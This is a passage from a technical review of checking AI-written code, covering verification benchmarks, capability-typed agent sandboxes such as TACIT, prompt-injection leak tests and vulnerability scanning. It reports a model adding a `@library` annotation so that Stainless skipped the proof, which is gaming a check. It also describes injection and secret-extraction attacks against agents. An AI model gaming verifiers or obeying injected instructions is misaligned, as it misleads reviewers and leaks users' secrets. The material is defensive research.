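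On 100 C programs, 85 per cent of the full method's translations compiled. The rate fell to 79 per cent when the software could delete only single statements, and to 74 per cent when the model didn't receive the error messages during an attempt. It was 70 per cent when the software stopped at the first error and started a new attempt.

These checks didn't make the translations behave correctly. Most of the 300 translations in the main experiment compiled, but only 8.3 per cent fully matched the original program in testing. When the model instead repaired programs after finishing them, 9.3 per cent matched, which is not a meaningful difference. The compiler was the only check during C-to-Rust generation, but the method could in principle also run tests on each finished function.

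### The Stainless trial

A verifier can check behaviour too, if the model can write code that the verifier accepts. Sternfeld and colleagues tried this with Stainless before they built TypePilot. They gave six open models three small tasks: computing a Fibonacci number, computing a factorial, and testing whether one list is part of another. Each model had to write both the code and the conditions to prove. Some prompts included two worked examples.

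No model reliably wrote code that compiled. Stainless supports only part of Scala, and the models kept using unsupported features. Qwen3-32B called `sliding`, an ordinary Scala list operation that Stainless lists lack. Another program used `println`, Scala's usual command for printing text. Some programs also contained syntax errors. Sternfeld and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little Stainless code.

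One factorial program did compile. Its main function looked roughly like this:

```scala
@library
def factorial(num: BigInt): BigInt = {
  decreases(num)
  if (num == 0) BigInt(1) else factorial(num - 1) * num
}
```

The annotation `@library` makes Stainless skip a function, on the assumption that someone has verified it elsewhere. The model put it on a function that was meant to establish correctness. The program passed because Stainless never checked the important parts, and a user who saw only the result could easily have mistaken it for a proof.

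The skipped check mattered because, given −1, the function calls itself with −2, then −3, and never reaches 0. `decreases(num)` asserts that `num` counts down towards an end, which is true only if `num` starts at 0 or above. Stainless should have rejected the function for lacking a precondition that requires this.

### Verified code in 2026

Models have since become much better at writing proofs in languages with more public code than Stainless. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested models on writing programs with proofs from formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. The paper also reports a rise from 68 to 96 per cent on an older Dafny benchmark, but the 96 per cent combines several models' results. The best single model reached about 89 per cent, according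 to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

Proofs still looked like the main obstacle in May 2026. *VeriContest* (2026) tested ten models on programming-contest problems in Rust. The top score was 97.51 per cent for writing code from a description, but 13.82 per cent for writing only the Verus proof, given the code and its specification.

By October, the same benchmark was no longer difficult. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, translated its programs and specifications into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each. For one short function, which reverses the digits of a number, it wrote about 150 lines of proof in two minutes and found the loop invariant by itself. (The paper comes from Asymptotic,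 the company that makes the verifier.)

Part of this jump comes from the test conditions. The May scores count only a model's first answer, while Opus could run Lean any number of times and correct its proof. But newer models are also far better. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none, and its successor Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every setting except the lowest. The change of language probably matters less. When Serbanuta and colleagues reran the benchmark's Verus test on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, Opus 5.5 failed on only one.

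Other Lean results support the same conclusion. *Eureka* (2026) collects scores on VERINA, a set of 189 small programming tasks. General-purpose models proved at most 19.6 per cent of them, even with 128 attempts per task, while agents that revised their work using Lean's error messages proved at least 84.7 per cent. The models and budgets differed, so feedback doesn't explain the whole gap. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), coding agents without special tools solved between 93 and 100 of 100 proof tasks from existing Lean projects.

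Larger programs are harder, especially when the agent must write both the code and the proofs. Ye and colleagues tested this in August 2026 on 43 multi-module codebases with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent met every specification in 27 codebases. No agent did so in ten others, mostly because of rules that involve several modules. Agents tended to prove each rule separately instead of building up a shared set of intermediate results.

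None of these results covers Stainless, so a team that uses it should run its own trial. In any language, the team also has to close the loophole that the factorial program used. Serbanuta and colleagues accept a Lean proof only if the agent has not changed the theorem or the code, and the proof uses no `sorry` and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The equivalent rule for Stainless would reject any new `@library` annotation.

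### A correct proof of the wrong specification

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, describe a program much like this one:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
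{
  result := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts the program, even though it returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. That result satisfies `MaxCorrect` because 0 isn't negative. A reviewer who reads only the `ensures` line would see nothing wrong, because the condition's name suggests that it covers correctness.

The bank's theorem would hold even if `createAccount` erased every other account, because the new account would still have a balance of 0. Ruling this out requires a second theorem, which states that all other balances stay the same.

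Some verified programs have no specification for their answers. Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for the HumanEval exercises, using a method from an earlier paper. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of them, but only 5.3 per cent of the accepted programs contained any postcondition, a general rule that a program's results must satisfy. For the others, Dafny checked only other properties, such as whether the program ends.

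In their own system, every verified component has a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11.48 per cent of the verified Rust programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.82 per cent on another. As in TypePilot, the same model writes the rules and the code, so one misunderstanding can end up in both. Some failures may have other causes, such as errors in translating Dafny to Rust.

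Specifications usually leave out speed as well. *P³* (2026) points out that agents can satisfy some benchmark specifications with exponential-time algorithms. The running time of such an algorithm may double with each additional item of input, so a provably correct program can be too slow to use on a long list.

People also make mistakes when they write specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a formal proof that a specification is impossible to meet, or that the reference code violates it. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed, but they can't expose a specification like `MaxCorrect`, which is easy to meet.

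A team can find many weak specifications by testing them before anyone writes a proof. The test checks whether a specification accepts right example answers and rejects wrong ones. For the list 5, 3, 7, a specification of the maximum should accept 7 and reject 0, 3 and 8, but `MaxCorrect` accepts all four. Serbanuta and colleagues checked 658 of their 1,007 translated specifications this way. The others needed a review, often because the test took too long or the specification covered too many values to try.

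## Limiting what generated code can do when it runs

A program can meet its specification and still do something the specification doesn't mention, such as deleting a file or sending a password to a stranger. The danger is greatest when an AI agent writes a program and runs it before anyone has read it. A type checker can reduce this danger without proving the program correct, by controlling which actions the code is allowed to take.

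Coding agents often have access to a whole project folder, including passwords and other secrets, and whatever they read or print goes to the outside company whose servers run the model. An agent may also read a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker has placed in a file or web page to give the model instructions. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents should act only by writing programs in a language whose types record permissions. The proposal uses Scala 3, which Odersky designed, with an experimental feature called capture checking.

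### Types that record capabilities

Capabilities, the values that code needs in order to act, date from the 1960s. A program that writes to a file, for example, needs a capability for that file and can't make one up. Capture checking adds a record, in each value's type, of the capabilities that the value holds. Suppose `log` is a capability for a log file:

```scala
val trim   = (s: String) => s.trim         // type: String -> String
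val record = (s: String) => log.write(s)   // type: String ->{log} Unit
```

The first function, `trim`, removes spaces from the ends of a text. The second writes the text to the log file and returns nothing useful, which Scala calls `Unit`. The braces contain the capture set, a list of the capabilities the function may use. A function type with a thin arrow and no list, like `trim`'s, describes a pure function, which holds no capabilities. A thick arrow, as in `String => Unit`, allows any capabilities.

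If two values have the same type apart from their capture sets C₁ and C₂, the first fits wherever the program expects the second as long as

C₁ ⊆ C₂

A pure function can therefore be used anywhere, because the empty set is a subset of every set. `record` can be used only where the program allows `log`.

### Keeping a secret inside a wrapper

Odersky and colleagues use this rule to let an agent work with secrets it can't see. A secret file's content arrives inside a wrapper type called `Classified`, whose main operation is `map`:

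```scala
trait Classified[T] {
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
}

val key: Classified[String] = readClassified("secrets/api-key.txt")

key.map(k => k.length)       // accepted, gives a Classified[Int]
key.map(k => log.write(k))   // rejected: this function holds log
```

`map` applies a function to the secret and wraps the result again. The thin arrow in its definition means the function must be pure. In the last line, the checker infers the type `String ->{log} Unit` for the function. `map` requires an empty capture set, but this one contains `log`, so the code fails to type-check and never runs.

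The function receives the secret as an argument and could leak it only by using a capability or returning it. It holds no capabilities, and `map` wraps whatever it returns. This reasoning assumes that code can't forge capabilities and that every action that could reveal the secret requires one. Printing therefore needs a capability too, since the cloud model reads what the agent prints.

The wrapper also restricts legitimate work. Even the length of the key stays wrapped, so the agent can't use it to decide what to do next. The agent can pass secrets that need more complicated processing to a second model that the user trusts, usually one on the user's own computer. For example, it can ask that model to summarise a secret contract. The summary comes back as a `Classified[String]`, which the agent can save to another secret file without reading it.

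### Access that expires

An agent gets access to ordinary files only within a marked block of code. The function `requestFileSystem` creates a capability for one folder, passes it to the block, and returns the block's result. This program tries to keep the access for later:

```scala
val readLater = requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("report.txt").read()   // rejected: fs would outlive the block
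}
```

The block returns a function that would read the file only when called. That function holds `fs`, so its type has to mention `fs`. But `fs` doesn't exist outside the block, so the result's type can't refer to it, and the checker rejects the program. Returning the text of the report would be fine, because a string holds no capabilities.

The type checker generally can't determine which path a program will use, so the library checks at run time that each path is inside the permitted folder and stops the program if it isn't. Access to the network and to other programs works the same way, with a list of permitted hosts or commands. Opening any of these blocks itself requires a capability, so a function inside `map` can't request new access.

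### Why safe mode bans casts and reflection

These limits fail if code can hide a capability from the type checker, and most languages have features that make this possible. A program could use a cast to relabel `record` as a pure function and pass it to `map`. It could also use reflection, which looks up functions by name while the program runs, to call file operations that the checker didn't check. Scala's safe mode bans casts and reflection, along with annotations that switch off checks.

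Safe mode also limits which libraries the code can call. A library must either follow the same rules or carry the annotation `@assumeSafe`, which means a programmer has taken responsibility for it. Scala's *Safe Mode* gives the example of an email function that shows each message to the user and sends it only after the user agrees. The agent can call this function but not the unrestricted one it wraps. VirtusLab's *Safe Scala an introduction* explains that the agent can't use `@assumeSafe` in its own code, because it could then approve anything it wrote.

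Safe mode does not prevent secrets from leaking through exceptions. A function inside `map` could put the secret into an error message and then crash. Tracking every possible crash in types would be impractical, since even a division can cause one. The trusted code therefore catches exceptions at run time and can wrap them like any other secret value.

The core type system of capture checking has machine-checked soundness proofs, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet proved that safe mode as a whole has the properties they need. The early software was also less strict than the design. According to lampepfl's *TACIT*, the GitHub project page of Odersky's laboratory, a separate program searched the agent's code for forbidden patterns as a stopgap until the compiler's safe mode was ready.

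### How TACIT runs an agent's code

TACIT is the system that puts these ideas together. Agents such as Claude Code connect to it through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving tools to agents. Each action then takes four steps:

1. The agent sends TACIT a piece of Scala code.
2. The Scala compiler checks the code. If it finds an error, the agent receives the message and can try again.
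3. If the code passes, TACIT runs it. The code reaches files, the network and other programs only through TACIT's library.
4. TACIT returns the output. If the code printed a secret, the agent sees `Classified(****)` and the user sees the real text in a separate window or file.

The safety argument depends on the compiler, the library, the software that runs the code and the local model all working as intended. Odersky and colleagues treat everything else as potentially malicious, including the cloud model, all the code it writes and every file or web page it reads. They limit what the model can do after a prompt injection, but don't try to stop the injection from influencing it.

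A user can undo the protection through careless settings. According to the project page, users should switch off the agent's built-in tools for files, commands and the web, because an agent that still has them can read the secrets without going through TACIT. The user also has to list the secret folders, and a password stored anywhere else reaches the agent as ordinary text. TACIT also accepts the address of any compatible service as its "local" model. If the user enters a cloud provider's address, the secrets go to that provider, and the type checker cannot detect this.

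### The leak test

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a small software project with a folder of passwords, customer data and confidential documents. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, which gave 120 trials. In 11 more trials, the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to have the authority to see them. They ran all 131 trials with two models, once with the secrets wrapped in `Classified` and once with the secrets as plain text. The table shows how many trials leaked a secret.

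| Trials | Secrets | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 with an injection | plain text | 0 | 3 |
| 120 with an injection | wrapped | 0 | 0 |
| 11 with a malicious user | plain text | 2 | 8 |
| 11 with a malicious user | wrapped | 0 | 0 |

Neither model leaked anything when secrets were wrapped. When secrets were in plain text, 98.5 per cent of Sonnet's trials and 91.6 per cent of MiniMax's were free of leaks. MiniMax was less safe than its average suggests. Most trials were injections, nearly all of which it resisted, but it gave away secrets to 8 of the 11 malicious users.

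Zero leaks in 131 trials would be modest evidence by itself, since a system that leaked 2 per cent of the time would have a 7 per cent chance of showing none. The main reason to expect no leaks is the argument from the types, and the test checks whether the software follows that argument.

Wrapping the secrets didn't stop the agents from doing their work. Sonnet completed 99.2 per cent of the ordinary tasks with wrapped secrets and 83.3 per cent with plain-text ones, while MiniMax completed 90.0 per cent with wrapped secrets and 88.3 per cent with plain-text ones. The large gap for Sonnet may come from the test itself, because Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection when the secrets were in plain text.

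### The cost in completed tasks

An agent that must write Scala might do worse than one that calls its tools in the usual way. Odersky and colleagues compared the two on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, and on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary tool calls | Typed Scala |
|---|---|---|---|
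| gpt-oss-120b | τ²-bench, airline | 43.8 | 45.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | τ²-bench, retail | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench, airline | 58.4 | 61.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench, retail | 75.1 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | τ²-bench, airline | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | τ²-bench, retail | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench Lite | 43.3 | 41.7 |

On τ²-bench, between 0.32 and 7.93 per cent of pieces of code needed a retry, depending on the model and domain, and one retry was usually enough. Odersky and colleagues attribute the small gains to clearer return types and helpful compiler errors. Another possible reason is that a program can combine several tool calls in one step, which would also help in an untyped language.

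The τ²-bench tools returned ordinary values, with nothing wrapped in `Classified`. The results therefore show that these models can write Scala well enough, but not how hiding data from them affects their performance.

A later system from the same group, *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), did worse. Its programs contain calls such as `agent[Int]("count the late orders")`, and the model writes the code for each call when the program reaches it. On τ²-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0 per cent of 392 tasks this way and 90.0 per cent with ordinary tool calls. That is a difference of about 55 tasks, though the paper describes the results as "on par". The compiler rejected 22.4 per cent of DeepSeek's code in the retail domain. With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it rejected 3.2 per cent in retail and 89 per cent in telecom.

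LACUNA is probably harder for a model to use because the whole conversation takes place in Scala, whereas TACIT's agents wrote to customers in plain text and used Scala only for actions. A team should measure rejection rates with its own model and tasks before choosing either design.

### Attacks that stay within the permissions

AgentDojo is a widely used test that hides instructions for the agent in emails, bank records, web pages and reviews. Odersky and colleagues moved its four domains to TACIT and ran 963 attacks against each of two models. One attack succeeded. The user had asked the agent to book a certain hotel, and the attacker had added a recommendation for a different one to the hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo counts any mention of the attacker's hotel as a success.

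Odersky and colleagues blame the scoring, because their rules allow public reviews to reach the user. That is fair, but the user did read the attacker's advertisement. Types can enforce rules about where information may go, but these rules permitted the attack.

In the same domains, eight attacks succeeded against LACUNA. Zhao and colleagues point out that types can't help when an attacker persuades the model to misuse a capability that the task needs. An agent that sends emails must have permission to send them, and a harmful email has the same type as a helpful one. The developer can only make each permission as narrow as possible, for example by allowing emails to colleagues but not to strangers.

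Odersky and colleagues list other problems that TACIT doesn't solve:

- The agent can still give wrong answers or make mistakes within its permissions.
- A program can reveal something about a secret through timing, if it takes longer for some secrets than for others.
- Other programs that the agent starts don't follow Scala's rules. If the agent may run a command, it can do whatever that command can do.

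The safety argument assumes the library is correct, so a mistake in it could also break the guarantees. The reusable part is about 1,000 lines, short enough to review carefully, but every new tool adds code that someone has to check.

### What sandboxes can't catch

Most coding agents rely on a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts a program to certain folders and network addresses. A sandbox works with any programming language and also restricts the other programs that the agent starts, which TACIT can't do. But a sandbox can't track information between two permitted actions. If an agent may read a contract and may also contact its cloud model, a sandbox allows it to send the contract to the model. TACIT checks where data goes, so it would reject a program that did this. Odersky and colleagues recommend using both.

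Many agents also check commands against a list of text patterns, which is easy to get wrong. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) cites a bug in Claude Code from March 2026. When the agent joined several commands together, the software checked only the first against its list of forbidden commands.

Capabilities can also work without a type checker. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) defines a capability as a pair (e, φ), where e is a kind of action, such as writing a file, and φ is a condition on its details, such as "the path lies inside the project folder". The software around the model stores these pairs and allows a tool call only if at least one pair covers it. *Lingering Authority* (2026) tests a similar system that grants coding agents extra permissions on request and withdraws them afterwards. A team can add such checks to an existing agent without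 making it write Scala.

### Tracking information at run time

Software can also track secrets while a program runs by attaching a label to each value, as CaMeL (2025) does. According to *SPA* (2026), CaMeL's labels record where a value came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy about which labels it accepts. The protection depends on someone having written every policy correctly. TACIT has a similar weakness, because someone has to decide which tools return `Classified` values.

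CaMeL runs programs in a restricted form of Python in which agents can't define their own functions. Odersky and colleagues argue that analysing such functions in advance, without types, can take exponential time in the worst case. Capture checking avoids this because each function's type lists the capabilities the function holds, so the checker can examine one function at a time.

Checking code before it runs also prevents some half-finished actions. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a program would subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and then return text where the caller needs a number. The compiler rejects the whole program, so the balance stays at 100. In a language that caught the mistake only at run time, the program would already have changed the balance. But a well-typed program can still stop halfway for other reasons, such as a path outside the permitted folder.

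Neither TACIT nor CaMeL consistently completed more AgentDojo tasks than the other. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9 per cent of the office tasks and CaMeL 81.4 per cent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3 per cent of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4 per cent. The CaMeL figures come from earlier runs by its developers, so differences other than the method may have contributed to these gaps.

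ELBA, a system by Zhou and colleagues, combines types with run-time labels. It uses Haskell, where a function's type shows whether it can affect the outside world. The types force the agent's code to use an existing library that tracks labels and blocks forbidden actions at run time. Once a model reads labeled data, the label applies to everything the model does afterward, so it isn't lost when the data enters the model's conversation as ordinary text.

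All four models that they tested resisted every standard attack in AgentDojo's Slack domain even without these rules. Attackers will probably find better injections, so Zhou and colleagues simulated the worst case by making the models that read the data follow the attacker's instructions. Each model went through 735 trials with the rules and 735 without:

| Model | Attacks resisted, no rules | Attacks resisted, with rules | Tasks completed, no rules | Tasks completed, with rules |
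|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

The rules stopped every attack, but the agents completed between 33 and 44 per cent fewer tasks because the rules also blocked legitimate work. Difficulty with Haskell was not the cause, since only 7 of 2,688 runs in the standard tests failed because the model couldn't write well-typed code.

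This is a general problem with tracking information, known as label creep. Once an agent has read something sensitive, everything it produces counts as sensitive too, and more and more actions become forbidden. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in groups of agents that share a task, without using real models. Labels spread less when agents could contact each other directly instead of through a coordinator, and when only a few agents handled sensitive data. But direct contact between n agents creates up to n(n − 1)/2 connections to monitor, which is 10 for 5 agents and 190 for 20.

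No arrangement of agents prevented label creep completely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. `Classified` allows for this with its `reveal` method, which unwraps a secret for anyone who holds the right capability. A person can hold that capability, but the agent doesn't. For example, if an agent has compared two secret contracts and needs the result before it can continue, a person could check whether they differ and release only that fact.

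## Testing what type-correct code can still get wrong

Restricting a program's permissions limits the damage it can do, but someone still has to find its faults. Even a strict type checker misses many of them, because the faulty code uses each value only in ways its type allows.

### Five faults the checker accepts

These lines could come from an online shop's invoice service:

```typescript
const due = price - tax;                        // should be price + tax
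const pdf = readFile("invoices/" + fileName);   // fileName may be "../customers.db"
const rows = new Array(pageSize).fill(blank);   // pageSize may be a billion
const invoice: Invoice = JSON.parse(reply);     // reply may contain no amount
return invoices.get(invoiceId);                 // may be another customer's invoice
```

TypeScript accepts code that subtracts when it should add, because both operations are valid on numbers. It also accepts a file name that leads out of the `invoices` folder, because the name is still a string. A huge page size passes too because it is still a number, although creating that many rows could use up the server's memory.

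`JSON.parse` returns `any`, so the compiler accepts the parsed data as an `Invoice` without checking it. A strict linter would reject this line, but a cast could silence it without validating the data. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how precisely programmers tell a computer what they want, calls this the boundary problem. The problem also affects formally verified programs, since they exchange data with databases and other unverified software.

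### An invoice that belongs to someone else

The last line has an access-control flaw. *ABSENTIA* (2026), which presents a tool for finding such flaws, uses a similar example, in which a web application requires visitors to log in and then shows them any invoice they ask for. Here is a fully typed version:

```typescript
type User = { id: string };
type Invoice = { id: string; ownerId: string; amount: number };

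function getInvoice(user: User, invoiceId: string): Invoice | undefined {
  console.log(`${user.id} requested invoice ${invoiceId}`);
  return invoices.get(invoiceId);
}
```

`invoices` holds every customer's invoices, and the function returns `undefined` if the requested one doesn't exist. The function uses no casts, but any customer can read any invoice by entering its number.

A separate `InvoiceId` type wouldn't help, because the number of Alice's invoice is still a valid invoice number when Bob enters it. Authorisation depends on the user and the invoice together, and the types above describe them separately. *ABSENTIA* contrasts this flaw with injection, where the danger comes from how data flows through a program.

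A test can expose the flaw if it includes a second customer:

```typescript
test("customers can open only their own invoices", () => {
  expect(getInvoice(alice, "7")?.amount).toBe(120);   // passes
  expect(getInvoice(bob, "7")).toBeUndefined();       // fails: Bob gets Alice's invoice
});
```

Someone who only wants to know whether the function works might write just the check for Alice.

A stronger type can expose the flaw before the program runs:

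```typescript
class OwnInvoice {
  private constructor(private readonly invoice: Invoice) {}

  static open(user: User, invoice: Invoice): OwnInvoice | undefined {
    return invoice.ownerId === user.id ? new OwnInvoice(invoice) : undefined;
  }

  get amount() { return this.invoice.amount; }
}
```

If `getInvoice` has to return an `OwnInvoice`, its original code no longer type-checks, because `invoices.get` returns an ordinary `Invoice`. The function that sends replies to customers should also accept only an `OwnInvoice`. Otherwise a model could remove the error by changing the return type back to `Invoice`.

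The `OwnInvoice` type records that an invoice passed an ownership check, but not for which user. A program that stores Alice's `OwnInvoice` and later sends it to Bob still type-checks.

The rule could also be wrong. The shop's accountant probably needs to see every invoice, but `OwnInvoice` prevents that. A model can't always work out such a policy from the code. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) tested models on 46 real access-control flaws. On average, the models repaired 37.68 per cent in one attempt, and 66.03 per cent with feedback and help finding the relevant code. The paper identifies working out each application's intended policy as the next problem to solve.

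The flaws are also hard to find automatically. *ABSENTIA*'s tool found 19 of 30 published access-control flaws, but a language model that checked all the tool's reports confirmed only 51 per cent of them.

### Exploits in code that security scanners had passed

Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, looked for code that passes an automatic inspection but fails when someone attacks it. They collected 1,355 Python samples from three sets of security-related code, one of them written by language models. The samples went through three stages:

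1. Two security scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, searched the files for known insecure patterns. They flagged 701 files and found nothing in the other 654.
2. GPT-5.4-nano read the 654 clean files five times each and listed possible weaknesses. The researchers kept those that it reported in at least three of the five runs, which left 394 in 235 files.
3. The same model wrote attacks for each possible weakness and ran them in containers, which are isolated environments, with no network access.

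The attacks produced confirmed exploits in 83 files and partly confirmed ones in another 12. Together, these 95 files made up 14.53 per cent of those that had passed the scanners.

This percentage doesn't show how often ordinary code is vulnerable, because 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses came from RedCode, a collection built around risky behaviour. In SecurityEval, a set of hand-written programming tasks, the attacks confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected weaknesses. The number of exploitable files could also be higher than 95, because the model attacked only the weaknesses it had suspected.

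Some confirmations are also weak evidence, because the same model proposed and tested each weakness and no person checked its results. The model confirmed all 29 suspected cases of poor random numbers, but confirming a case often required only showing that the code used a generator not meant for security.

The study didn't test a type checker, so it doesn't show how many well-typed programs are exploitable. The kinds of fault it found are more informative. Besides poor random numbers, the confirmed weaknesses included 27 cases of resource exhaustion, 7 of unsafe file paths and 6 of missing authorisation. Neither scanner reported missing authorisation in any of the 1,355 files.

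Ordinary types wouldn't be expected to catch these faults either. For example, a website might create the secret token that identifies a logged-in user in either of these ways:

```python
token = "%032x" % random.getrandbits(128)   # predictable
token = secrets.token_hex(16)               # suitable for security
```

Both lines produce a string of 32 characters, but an attacker who sees enough output from the `random` generator can predict its later output. A `SessionToken` type whose smart constructor always uses `secrets` would prevent this mistake. Resource exhaustion is harder to prevent with types. A type can limit the page size, but in most languages an endless loop still type-checks.

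### A type checker that uses plain English

A scanner needs a rule for each dangerous function, and an ordinary type checker needs someone to write the security rules as types. *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (Wang, Xu and Asokan, 2026) describes PySeType, an extension of the Python type checker pytype that gets this information from a language model instead. PySeType gives each value a "semantic type", a plain-English description such as "a file path provided by an external client".

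One of their examples is a web application that receives the path of a PDF file and passes it to a library function called `to_markdown`. PySeType analyses it as follows:

1. pytype traces the order in which the code can run, starting from the points where the application receives requests.
2. The model describes each new value. It describes the PDF's path as coming from an external client.
3. When the code changes a value or gives it a new name, the model updates the description. When two branches meet, it combines their descriptions.
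4. At each call to an outside library, the model goes through a checklist. For file paths, the tool reports a flaw if the function accesses a path, a client supplied part of that path, and the function doesn't make it safe.

This is still formally a typing judgement, Γ ⊢ e : τ, but τ is now a sentence, and a language model decides which sentence applies. PySeType therefore has no soundness theorem, and a program that passes may still contain the flaws it checks for, but it can detect dangers that nobody has written a rule for. Bandit and another scanner, CodeQL, missed the PDF flaw because they had no rule that `to_markdown` reads files.

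Wang and colleagues compared the tools on 80 flaws that developers had fixed between 2016 and 2018, and on 9 flaws published after the model's training data ended. Precision is the share of a tool's reports that were right, and recall is the share of flaws that it found. Both are in per cent:

| Tool | Precision, older flaws | Recall, older flaws | Precision, recent flaws | Recall, recent flaws |
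|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 67 | 39 | 67 | 22 |
| Bandit | 75 | 84 | 75 | 33 |
| Vulnhuntr (uses a language model) | 52 | 45 | 67 | 44 |
| PySeType | 87 | 87 | 78 | 78 |

PySeType did best, though its 78 per cent recall on the recent flaws is based on finding 7 out of only 9. A further test on 103 popular projects gives a better idea of what a team would experience. PySeType reported 33 flaws, of which 15 were serious and previously unknown, 2 were minor, and 16 were false alarms. Developers had confirmed 9 of the serious ones by the time of publication. An average project took 54 minutes to check and would have cost about $0.23 at commercial prices.

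Some errors come from the language model. In a project with five similar SQL injection flaws, the model flagged a database function as dangerous four times and classified the same function as harmless the fifth time. Others come from pytype, which can't follow code that a web framework calls indirectly or modules that a program chooses while running. PySeType also has no rule for missing authorisation, so it wouldn't check for the flaw in `getInvoice`.

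### Fewer warnings and safer programs

A team can return a scanner's warnings to the model, just as it returns type errors. Kadam's comparison of feedback with repeated attempts also tested whether this makes code safer, using the scanner's own findings and attacks on the running programs. These are the results for two of the four models, in per cent:

| Method | Claude Opus 5.5: flagged as insecure | Claude Opus 5.5: works and resists attack | gpt-oss-120b: flagged as insecure | gpt-oss-120b: works and resists attack |
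|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 42.7 | 58.5 | 44.9 | 26.4 |
| Best of four attempts | 31.2 | 60.5 | 37.8 | 34.0 |
| Feedback, up to four calls | 13.8 | 61.5 | 16.1 | 30.5 |

Compared with keeping the best of four attempts, feedback more than halved the share of flagged programs but made no statistically clear difference to the share that worked and resisted attack. The other two models showed the same pattern. The two shares come from different sets of tasks.

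Kadam also compared 29 published techniques for writing more secure code, using one model. The baseline was again to generate several programs and keep the best. Compared with that baseline, 23 techniques reduced scanner warnings, but only 6 increased the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

A drop in warnings can therefore mislead, like a higher compilation rate under constrained decoding when fewer programs pass their tests.

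A team also needs tests that try to misuse the program, because code that passes tests of ordinary behaviour can still be insecure. On SusVibes, a set of tasks from real codebases, the leading models' task pass rates were 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests.

*The Specification Spectrum* recommends property-based testing, in which software generates many random inputs and checks that a rule holds for all of them. For `getInvoice`, the rule could be that a user never receives someone else's invoice. Like a formal specification, the rule can be too weak. The essay's test of a sorting function checks only that the result is in ascending order, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass.

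### Whether passing checks make reviewers less careful

A reviewer might read a change less closely after seeing that it passed its type check. There seems to be no study of this for type checks, and the evidence on related questions is mixed.

Some older research on human-written code points the other way. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018) found that the result of an automated build affects whether people take part in a review. A build usually compiles the code, so in a language such as Java it includes a type check. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), participation is higher when builds pass. However, *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) cites a finding that automated builds and tests reduce review comments by about one per pull request. Reviewers may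 have had fewer problems to find, or may have looked less carefully.

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1 per cent wanted more evidence before approving AI-written code. If they couldn't verify part of a change in time, 43.9 per cent said they would block the change if AI had written it, compared with 19.4 per cent if a person had.

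People may not act the way they report acting. Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept changes to code. The developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex, and labelling it as AI-written made no clear difference. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) includes a complaint that reviewers approve code faster when it looks professional.

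People also struggle to judge checks written by a model. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) showed 86 Python programmers assertions, which are statements about what should be true when code runs. The programmers judged 74 per cent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident either way. A reviewer could just as easily overlook a wrong rule in a model-written test or type.

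Adding an AI reviewer may not be enough to catch the errors that a type checker misses. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which model-written reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones. One experienced developer in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) described skipping a careful review because a summary was confidently worded.

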